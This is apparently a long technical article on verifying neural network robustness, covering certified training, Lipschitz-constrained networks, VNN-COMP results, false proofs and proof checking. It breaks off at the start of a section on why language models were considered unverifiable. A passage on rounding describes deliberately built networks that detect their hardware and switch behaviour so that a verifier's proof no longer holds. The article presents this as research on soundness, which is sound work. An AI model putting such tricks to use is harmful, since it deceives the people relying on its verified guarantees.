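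Neither ordinary nor adversarial training optimizes for stable neurons or tight bounds. Tjeng and colleagues found that the training method greatly affected how many neurons were unstable, so one remedy is to optimize the verifier's own bounds during training. Another is to build the network from layers whose sensitivity to input changes is known in advance, so that verification takes almost no further work.

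### Putting the bounds into training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the network does badly on a picture. With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−m)),

which is close to zero for a large positive margin and grows steadily as the margin becomes negative. With more classes, the formula has one exponential for each wrong class.

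Training for robustness would ideally reduce the loss at the worst picture in the perturbation set, but finding that picture is as hard as verification itself, so training has to use a substitute. Adversarial training uses the worst picture an attack finds, which gives a loss no higher than the true worst case. *Certified training* computes the loss from a verifier's lower bound on the margin, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With two classes, a certified loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the bound on the margin is positive and the picture is provably safe.

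These losses can differ widely, as they do for the two-neuron network. Its margin is 2.5 at the centre of the perturbation set, so the ordinary loss is 0.08. The smallest margin in the set is 0.5, so the true worst-case loss is 0.47. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin, and the loss computed from that bound is 1.70.

Gowal and colleagues introduced training with interval bounds in 2018. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give their loss as

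κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss).

The weight κ falls from 1 to 0 while ε grows to its final value, often over hundreds of passes through the data. The network thus learns to classify first and only gradually has to make its answers provable. Training was unstable without this slow schedule.

The interval loss changes the network by penalising wide ranges. The width of a weighted sum's range is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight, so training can narrow the range by shrinking weights. It can also push a neuron's input below zero for the whole perturbation set, which makes the ReLU return exactly zero and add no width. Narrower ranges are also less likely to straddle zero, so both changes leave fewer unstable neurons for branch and bound to split.

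Training also discourages the dependencies that interval arithmetic can't track. In the two-neuron network, the bound is loose because x₂ raises z₁ and lowers z₂. Suppose training sets both weights on x₂ to zero, so that z₁ and z₂ both equal x₁. Now h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 0.5. This bound is exact and equals the old network's true minimum, so the new network is no more robust, but a single interval calculation is now enough to prove its robustness.

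However, the new network ignores x₂. In a real classifier, training may discard the information needed to tell a cat from a dog. Stable neurons also limit the network, because it is linear wherever all of them are stable and so is less able to bend the boundary between two classes around difficult pictures. Pure interval training for ε = 2/255 gives an ordinary accuracy of about 67% on CIFAR-10, some 20 percentage points below adversarial training.

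In practice, the loosest bounds, interval bounds, have trained the best networks, even though tighter bounds exaggerate the danger less. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness of interval bounds. CROWN's lower line, for example, switches its slope from 0 to 1 when u overtakes −l, so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and works poorly with such jumps, whereas interval bounds change gradually.

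### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Later methods keep interval arithmetic but apply it more sparingly. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first attacks the picture to find an adversarial example, then computes interval bounds only for a small box near it, inside the full perturbation set. In the two-neuron network, suppose the attack finds the corner where x₁ and x₂ are both 1. SABR might then use the box where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. In this box, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 0 and the loss is 0.69, compared with 1.70 for the full set.

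MTL-IBP mixes the two substitutes for the worst-case loss directly:

(1 − α) · (loss at the adversarial example) + α · (interval loss).

Here α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. With α = 0.01, the two-neuron network has a loss of 0.49, just above the true worst case of 0.47.

Neither loss is a sound bound. SABR's box in the example misses the corner (1, −1), where the margin is just as small. This does no harm, because a complete verifier checks the finished network over the full perturbation set, and only its result counts towards certified accuracy.

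The best α is usually small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet with a similar mixed loss. Ordinary accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more pictures correctly, but then dropped sharply once the interval term was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

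Their own method, AD-CERT, also uses a *teacher*, a second network that has already been adversarially trained. The new network receives the attacked picture and learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the original. An interval term keeps the new network verifiable. De Palma's CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but trains the new network to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The verifier checked the adversarially trained networks on only the first 500 pictures.

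| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 88.2% / 1.2% | 78.2% / 0.0% |
| Interval bounds | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the newer methods gained about 9 percentage points of certified accuracy over plain interval training and recovered more than half of the lost ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by only half a point, and ordinary accuracy is still low. AD-CERT's network labels 53.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 73.6% for its teacher. Better verifiers would hardly raise certified accuracy, since 36.7% of the pictures withstand AutoAttack and the current verifier already proves 35.8% robust.

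The figures at 2/255 are less settled. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for good training settings and improved SABR by more than one percentage point on both measures, beating every earlier result they knew of. The best certified accuracy at 2/255 is therefore about 65%, give or take a point. They also found that researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. When they repeated the search on separate images, every method did worse on the test set, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

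Verification after training also takes a lot of computation. Checking the SABR networks from that search took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and did not change the networks' ranking. The approach has not scaled well to harder tasks. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma reached an ordinary accuracy of 28.6% and a certified accuracy of 14.1% at ε = 1/255.

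### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

With a different kind of network, certification needs one division instead of a search. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a score f has Lipschitz constant K, then for any two pictures x and x′

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖.

Take a classifier with two classes that answers "cat" when f is positive and "dog" when it is negative. To change the label, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, so the score must change by at least |f(x)|. A move of length r can change it by at most K · r. The attacker therefore needs K · r ≥ |f(x)|, and the label is safe within the radius

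|f(x)| / K.

In a two-class classifier that labels an image by the sign of its score, let K be the most the score can change per unit of change in the image. If the score is 2.1 and K is 3, no change smaller than 0.7 can alter the label. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the top score and each of the others, and the smallest resulting radius is the certified one. Any upper bound on K gives a sound certificate, and one bound works for every image and every radius.

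A good limit is hard to find for a deep network. Computing the exact constant generally takes too much computation, so the usual method multiplies the constants of the layers. This is sound, since each layer can stretch a distance by at most its own constant, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although together they leave every picture unchanged. Ten such pairs have a true constant of 1 but a product of about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small.

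*Orthogonal* matrices avoid this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and preserves all distances, so its constant is exactly 1. A chain of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its constant is also 1, which equals the product of the individual constants.

The two-neuron network happens to have this property, apart from a scale factor. Its first layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which multiplies every Euclidean distance by √2. The ReLUs can't increase distances, and the final sum h₁ + h₂ can increase them by at most another factor of √2. The output therefore changes by at most twice the distance the input moves. The margin at the centre is 2.5, so the certificate gives an ℓ2 radius of 2.5/2 = 1.25. No larger radius would be correct, because the margin is exactly zero at (1.25, 0).

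A ReLU between the matrices turns every negative number into zero, which erases differences that the network may need to build up a large margin. Lipschitz networks therefore usually replace it with MinMax, a non-linear function that takes two numbers and returns both, with the larger one first.

Most of these networks target the ℓ2 distance, but SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), has a known constant for the ℓ∞ distance. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reaches 54.8% ordinary accuracy and 40.4% certified accuracy, well ahead of every ReLU network in the table. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), raised the certified accuracy to 41.8% by adding ten million computer-generated images to the training data, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. De Palma suspects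 that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius. At 2/255, the ReLU networks do better, and SortNet certifies only 56.9%.

### Scaling up to ImageNet

Until 2023, deterministic certificates of useful strength existed only for small images. Hu, Zou and colleagues traced part of the problem to residual blocks, which most deep vision networks use, in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023). A residual block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction computed by a few layers. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual upper bound on the block's constant is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if the change in x and the change in g(x) point in the same direction. They rarely do in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the error compounds over dozens of blocks.

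Their network, LiResNet, makes the correction a single linear operation. The whole block is then linear, so a standard numerical method can estimate its constant closely. The non-linear steps come between the blocks. LiResNet includes the constant in the training loss, which takes less memory than forcing its weights to be orthogonal. On ImageNet, it labelled 45.6% of the pictures correctly and certified 35.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 validation pictures took less than a minute, less time than Cohen and colleagues needed to certify a single picture with randomized smoothing.

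A Lipschitz limit also restricts what a network can learn. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), the same research group points out that even large versions of LiResNet couldn't memorise the CIFAR-10 training pictures, which ordinary networks do easily. Generated pictures helped again, and together with an improved network they raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.2% to 78.1% at a radius of 36/255. The paper's explanation is that generated pictures are easier on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on odd cases.

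In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) went back to orthogonal weights for most of their network, BRONet. They built orthogonal convolutions using Fourier transforms, which work well but slow down training.

LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) present in *LipNeXt*, removes that bottleneck and has between 1 and 2 billion parameters in its ImageNet versions. An ordinary training step changes each weight separately and so destroys orthogonality. Earlier methods restored it with an expensive formula at every step. LipNeXt multiplies the current matrix X by another orthogonal matrix:

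X → X · exp(S), where exp(S) ≈ I + S + S²/2.

Here I is the identity matrix, and S is a small matrix whose transpose equals −S. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. Large networks learn in small steps, so two or three terms of the series after I are usually accurate enough. After each pass through the data, the program replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix to stop errors from accumulating.

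LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with pictures that wrap around at the edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the picture and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and lets the orthogonal matrices mix the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The non-linear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The final pooling step takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, which also keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1.

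The table compares results on ImageNet, again as ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The two radii come from separately trained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training data | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | under 100 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
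| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Without generated data, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy 3.6 percentage points higher than BRONet's at the smaller radius. With generated data, BRONet comes within half a point of it using less than a twentieth of the parameters, and beats the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt. LipNeXt might also gain from generated data, as it did on CIFAR-10, but there is no such result for ImageNet. LipNeXt's clearest advantages are in ordinary accuracy, where it leads by almost 5 points, and at radius 1, where its certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's.

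Larger networks seem to achieve higher certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with about 16 times as many parameters. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers, however, brought no gain.

### How small the certified changes are

LiResNet takes ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. LipNeXt adapts LiResNet's layout and presumably uses the same size. An attacker who spreads a change of length r evenly over n values changes each one by r/√n, and the square root of 150,528 is about 388. Spread this way, a radius of 36/255 allows a change of 0.09 steps per value on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and a radius of 1 allows 0.66 steps.

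An ordinary image file stores values only in whole steps, so an attacker limited to the smaller radius can change 1,296 of the 150,528 values by one step each, which is less than 1% of the picture. An attacker limited to the larger radius can change 65,025 values this way, or 43%. The altered photographs that fooled AlexNet had an average distortion of about 1.7 steps, which is 18 times what the smaller radius allows and 2.5 times what the larger one allows.

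Randomized smoothing still certifies larger changes, though only with a statistical guarantee. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, Hu and colleagues report 52.2% for their deterministic method and 65.5% for the best smoothing method in their comparison.

LipNeXt shows that deterministic certificates are possible for a vision network with 2 billion parameters, not only for small ones. However, this doesn't help certify large networks that already exist. Hu and colleagues note that certifying a network after ordinary training usually either takes too much computation or gives results that are too imprecise, and that the problem gets worse as networks grow. LipNeXt's designers chose its weights, shifts, non-linear steps and pooling to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. The network still mislabels 43% of unaltered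 ImageNet pictures.

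## Which vision networks have been verified, and how reliably

The number of parameters in a vision network is a poor guide to whether researchers have managed to verify it. A network built like LipNeXt can have 2 billion parameters and still take almost no time to certify, while verifiers still run out of time on ordinary image classifiers with fewer than 4 million.

### Three meanings of size

Two other numbers usually matter more: how many neurons are unstable, and how many input values an attacker may change.

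The number of parameters mostly determines how much time and memory one round of bound propagation takes, because the verifier multiplies by the same weights as the network does. GPUs handle this work well. Unstable neurons loosen the bounds, and each one can double the number of cases the verifier has to check. Each input value that can change widens the ranges from the start and lowers the final bound over an ℓ∞ set by ε times a weight.

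The number of inputs also determines whether a verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, which a verifier can check and halve again if necessary, but doing the same with 3,072 inputs gives 2^3072 boxes, which is too many to check.

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, includes networks of very different shapes. Kaulen and colleagues report that one set of networks in the 2025 edition had up to 67 million parameters (many of them zero) but only two inputs, and five of the seven tools solved every task. The networks in another set combined an image generator with a network that estimates the distance to a car in the generated picture. They had up to 68 million parameters and five inputs, and three tools solved every task.

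The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did much worse on two classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It left 71 of 200 tasks unsolved on these networks, which have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 perturbed input values. It left 75 of 200 unsolved on two vision transformers that have only about 70,000 parameters but whose attention layers cause separate difficulties.

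VGG-16, an older classifier for ImageNet photographs, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values, but only one pixel changes in the smallest competition tasks. Each first-layer neuron depends on a 3-by-3 patch of pixels, so the change reaches 9 positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 of about 3.2 million neurons. The change affects more neurons in later layers, but far fewer can become unstable than if every pixel changed.

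A benchmark called Relusplitter changes only the number of unstable neurons. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, suppose z always lies between 1 and 3, so that ReLU(z) is stable. One could replace it with

ReLU(ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2).

The expression inside the outer ReLU always equals z, so the result is the same. But z − 2 ranges from −1 to 1, which makes both inner ReLUs unstable, so the verifier has to relax or split them. The networks in this benchmark have at most 625,000 parameters. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of a mixture of original and rewritten tasks, and the next best tool solved 35%.

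### From 300 neurons to ImageNet

ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Its standard test has ten safety properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. In the original experiments these took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools decided all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved the property in 139 tasks and found a counterexample in the other 47, which is a set of flight measurements for which the network violates the property.

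Three tools repeated this result in 2026, and MathWorks' MATLAB documentation now includes the problem as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. Fast bounds alone are still not enough to solve it. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, decided only 92 of the 186 tasks.

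Work on image classifiers began with MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of thousands to tens of thousands of neurons, such as the one with 48,064 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues verified. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* raised the size to about a million neurons. Its verifier, GPUPoly, computes DeepPoly's bounds on a GPU and can prove robustness for the 34-layer residual network ResNet-34. Because GPUPoly doesn't split the problem into cases, it returns "unknown" when the linear bounds are too loose, however much time it has. VGG-16, now used regularly in verification competitions, has more than 13 million ReLUs.

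Such records are weak evidence of how a verifier will do on someone else's network. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, point out that researchers often test a new method on a few networks made for that purpose. Researchers have presented several methods as the best without comparing them directly. König and colleagues ran a range of verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. No verifier was best in every case, and the leading ones often solved different tasks. Most of the verifiers worked only on ReLU networks.

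### The competition and its results

The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, each a set of related tasks. The 16 that at least half of the teams voted for formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Whoever proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each of its tasks, and these limits could total at most six hours. The best tool on each benchmark got 100 points and the others got a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 tasks counted as much as one with 1,080.

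α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the regular track. All 124 that it left unsolved involved image recognition: 71 from CIFAR-100, 25 from TinyImageNet, 27 from a set of small classifiers with short time limits and one from an indoor object recogniser. The table shows its results on the main benchmarks with larger classifiers.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
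|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The VGG-16 row is hard to interpret, even though it looks the most impressive. It has only 18 tasks, which range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the benchmark's description doesn't give the size of ε. The six-hour budget also allowed an average of 20 minutes for each VGG-16 task, compared with 100 seconds for a CIFAR-100 task.

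The other two rows do not give certified accuracy, because α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed both benchmarks, left out the easy pictures, those that plain CROWN could verify. They kept a small share of pictures with known adversarial examples, about 18%, to catch unsound tools that wrongly verify them. König and colleagues note that in the 2022 competition the image benchmarks also excluded pictures that the network mislabels.

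Excluding misclassified pictures raises a tool's benchmark result relative to the network's certified accuracy, while excluding pictures that CROWN verifies lowers it. Suppose a network labels 60 of 100 pictures correctly and CROWN verifies 30 of them. The benchmark then contains the other 30 correctly labelled pictures. If a tool proves 15 of those, its result is 50%, while the network's certified accuracy is (30 + 15)/100 = 45%. If the network had labelled 90 pictures correctly and CROWN had verified 60, proving 15 of the remaining 30 would again give the tool 50%, but the certified accuracy would be 75%.

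SuperSimple's 2026 results show how strong the filter is. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the best tool but proved nothing. On the set of small classifiers, whose proposers describe no such filter, it solved 147 of 180 tasks, while the best tools solved 152.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN left 40 CIFAR-100 tasks unsolved, down from 71, after proving 127 and finding 33 counterexamples. Some of the improvement may come from the use of different images. In an aircraft-maintenance benchmark where several tools solved every task in both years, the number of counterexamples fell from 23 to 17, so the tasks must have changed. The organisers list benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year as a future idea.

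α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. König and colleagues caution that developers see the benchmarks in advance and adapt their tools to them. An ordinary user, who runs a verifier with its default settings, should expect somewhat worse results.

### What verifiers still cannot decide

Ladner and colleagues also report a test of six networks without the filter. The networks were trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with an interval loss. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%. Those timeouts alone took about 830 hours of computation.

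| Network and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

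At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. These results don't establish which network is more robust, because the verifier timed out on some pictures. If all of those pictures are robust, the wide network's robust accuracy is 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. At ε = 8/255, the verifier proves or refutes robustness for nearly every picture.

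The 2026 competition used 60 tasks from these networks, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had already timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and the next best tool solved 33.

Verifiers often find counterexamples for networks without special training. One 2025 benchmark used classifiers for German traffic signs, the best of which labelled 96% of its test pictures correctly. Across 45 tasks at five sizes of ε, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 and proved none. These networks round most of their internal values to 1 or −1, which may make them unusually fragile. In the set of small classifiers, which includes networks with and without special training, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 131 of 180 tasks and proved 22.

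Some benchmarks replace the ℓ∞ distance with a change that a person would recognise. In the indoor object benchmark, the camera moves or turns slightly, and the proof covers every picture in which each pixel stays between its darkest and brightest values during the movement. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 tasks in 2025 and proved 94 of them. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark covers object detection, using pictures of 52 by 52 pixels and replacing the detector's main part with a much smaller network. The property requires only that at least one predicted box still matches the right object. α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 tasks.

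### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers have bugs. The organisers can easily catch a false counterexample by running the network on the submitted picture. A false proof is much harder to catch because nobody knows the right answer to most tasks in advance. A tool therefore normally loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

In 2025 the organisers also found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation when they reran the picture through the network and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The table gives the number of penalised answers (wrong answers and missing counterexamples) in the regular track.

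| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer calls its proofs "high-confidence but unsound", so its figures are not surprising. The others are meant to be sound.

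NNV's 19 penalties all come from CIFAR-100, where it reported proofs for 190 of the 200 tasks, far more than any other tool. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of them, so at least 19 tasks had both. Under exact scoring, NNV had no penalties and won the benchmark. With the tolerance, it lost 150 points for each of the 19 contradicted proofs and came last.

The counts imply that NNV's other 171 proofs cover every task without a known counterexample. α,β-CROWN confirmed 100 of these. Only NNV reported proofs for the remaining 71, and the competition has no way to check them. NNV has a mode that gives only statistical guarantees for large networks, but Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether it produced these answers. NNV proved nothing on the similar TinyImageNet network.

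Tasks with known answers can expose false proofs. SoundnessBench, which α,β-CROWN's developers proposed, consists of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. All 50 tasks in 2025 had a counterexample, so a reported proof most likely meant the tool had a bug. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported proofs for 12, and CORA reported proofs for 18. Both tools received points for these proofs under exact scoring but lost points for every one when the tolerance was applied.

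Another such benchmark turns logic puzzles with known answers into small ReLU networks. Three tools solved all 100 puzzles in 2025, and another tool, SobolBox, got 33 wrong.

An error can also come from software that the verifier depends on. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The verifier Marabou passed its equations for vision transformers to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed on tasks where Brix and colleagues expected counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's developers discovered the problem, and the Marabou team had not resolved it when the report came out.

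The organisers changed the rules again for 2026 because a tolerance also changes the property being checked. Suppose the true margin is never below 0.0000005. A verifier can correctly prove the original property, but with a tolerance of one millionth, another tool can submit a picture with that margin as a counterexample, and both answers count as right. PyRAT's two penalised proofs in 2025 may be cases like this, since they counted as correct under exact scoring.

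In the 2026 competition, a counterexample must lie inside the perturbation set, with no numerical tolerance. The organisers run it on one fixed version of the software, and if it breaks the property there, again with no tolerance, it can overturn another tool's proof. If it falls short of breaking the property by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn a proof.

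The 2026 figures also show that a tool with a good record can become less reliable in its next version. nnenum went from no penalties to 58, in a year when its developers had changed how it handles convolutions and added some support for residual networks. Ladner and colleagues don't give the cause of the increase. A new tool, Agate, had 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

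Another newcomer, Vibecheck, came second overall, solving 3,108 tasks in the regular track compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. It received no penalties, which means only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of its proofs. Its developers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write it in two months.

### Rounding and deployment

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a slightly different network from the one in use. Computers usually store a network's values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. In this format every whole number up to 16,777,216 is exact, but the next one, 16,777,217, doesn't exist. The sum

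(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216

therefore comes out as 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. GPUs add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines.

The differences are usually tiny and matter only when the margin is close to zero, but an attacker can look for such cases. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images that a complete verifier could only just prove robust, and found adversarial examples inside perturbation sets it had verified as safe. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

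A common remedy for rounding errors is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the final range is certain to contain the exact answer. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this sense on a CPU, but they don't claim this for its faster GPU calculations.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that careful rounding is not enough, because it gives limits on what the network would compute in exact arithmetic, which the deployed network doesn't use. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order or precision of its calculations, and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to these networks.

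For example, a malicious developer could put the sum above into a network, subtract 1 from the result and multiply by a huge weight. In exact arithmetic this adds nothing to any score, so a proof succeeds. On a machine that adds first, the result is −1 times the weight, which can change the label. A large margin in the proof doesn't help, because the developer can make the weight as large as they like.

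These networks were built to deceive, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything similar. If users trained the network themselves, a proved margin of 0.3 leaves plenty of room for typical rounding errors. The attack matters more for a company that receives a network and its proof from a supplier it doesn't trust.

### Proofs that another program can check

The competition's organisers eventually want to require tools to submit their proofs, as they already submit counterexamples. A second, much simpler program would then check each proof, so nobody would have to trust the verifier's code.

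For a branch-and-bound verifier, such a proof lists all the cases and gives a reason why each one contains no counterexample. In the two-neuron network, for example, a counterexample with both ReLUs on would need

2x₁ ≥ 2.5.

The perturbation set requires x₁ ≤ 1, and doubling this gives

2x₁ ≤ 2.

They can't both be true, so the reason consists of the two inequalities and their multipliers, 1 and 2. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

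The verifier may need a long search to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. It can use exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the proof. It must also confirm that the cases cover the whole perturbation set and that every relaxation contains its ReLU. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who work on NeuralSAT, have since published their own method for generating and checking proofs.

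The main difficulty is the length of the proofs. A verifier can go through hundreds of thousands of cases for one property, and the proof needs a certificate for every final case. Checking proofs would have exposed the false ones on SoundnessBench, but a checked proof still describes the network in exact arithmetic, and the network may behave differently on the machine where it runs.

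## The stated reasons language models could not be verified

By 2025, verifiers could prove properties of some vision networks with more than 100 million parameters, but researchers gave several reasons why similar proofs were infeasible for large language models. A reason can explain this difference only if it applies to language models and not to the image classifiers that verifiers already handle.

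### Who gave which reason

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, May 2023) gave scale as one reason. Language models had billions or trillions of parameters, and the survey called methods that work through a network layer by layer computationally impractical at that size. It also noted that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, while most verification techniques assume a fixed answer. Huang and colleagues knew of no research on verifying large language models and recommended *black-box* methods, which only send inputs to a model and read its outputs.

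Two months later, Bensalem and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, wrote that existing verifiers could handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changeable inputs. They expected these limits to be a bigger problem for language models.

Levy and colleagues added in April 2025 that verification is NP-complete and slows down exponentially as networks grow, and that it requires access to the weights, which users of many commercial models don't have. In December 2025, Wadhwa and colleagues named scale as the usual reason for considering sound verification infeasible. They also noted that existing verifiers expect one definite output for each input. In October 2026, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues pointed out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length.

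Together, these claims form an argument with five premises:

1. A language model is too large for a verifier to process.
2. Verification is NP-complete, so it can take exponentially long.
3. A verifier needs the weights, and most users can't get them.
4. There are too many possible prompts for a proof to cover.
5. Existing verifiers assume one output per input, while a language model usually picks its tokens at random.

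Random output sets language models apart from image classifiers. Size, hardness, access and the number of inputs separate the two less clearly, because they can also be problems for image classifiers.

### Size

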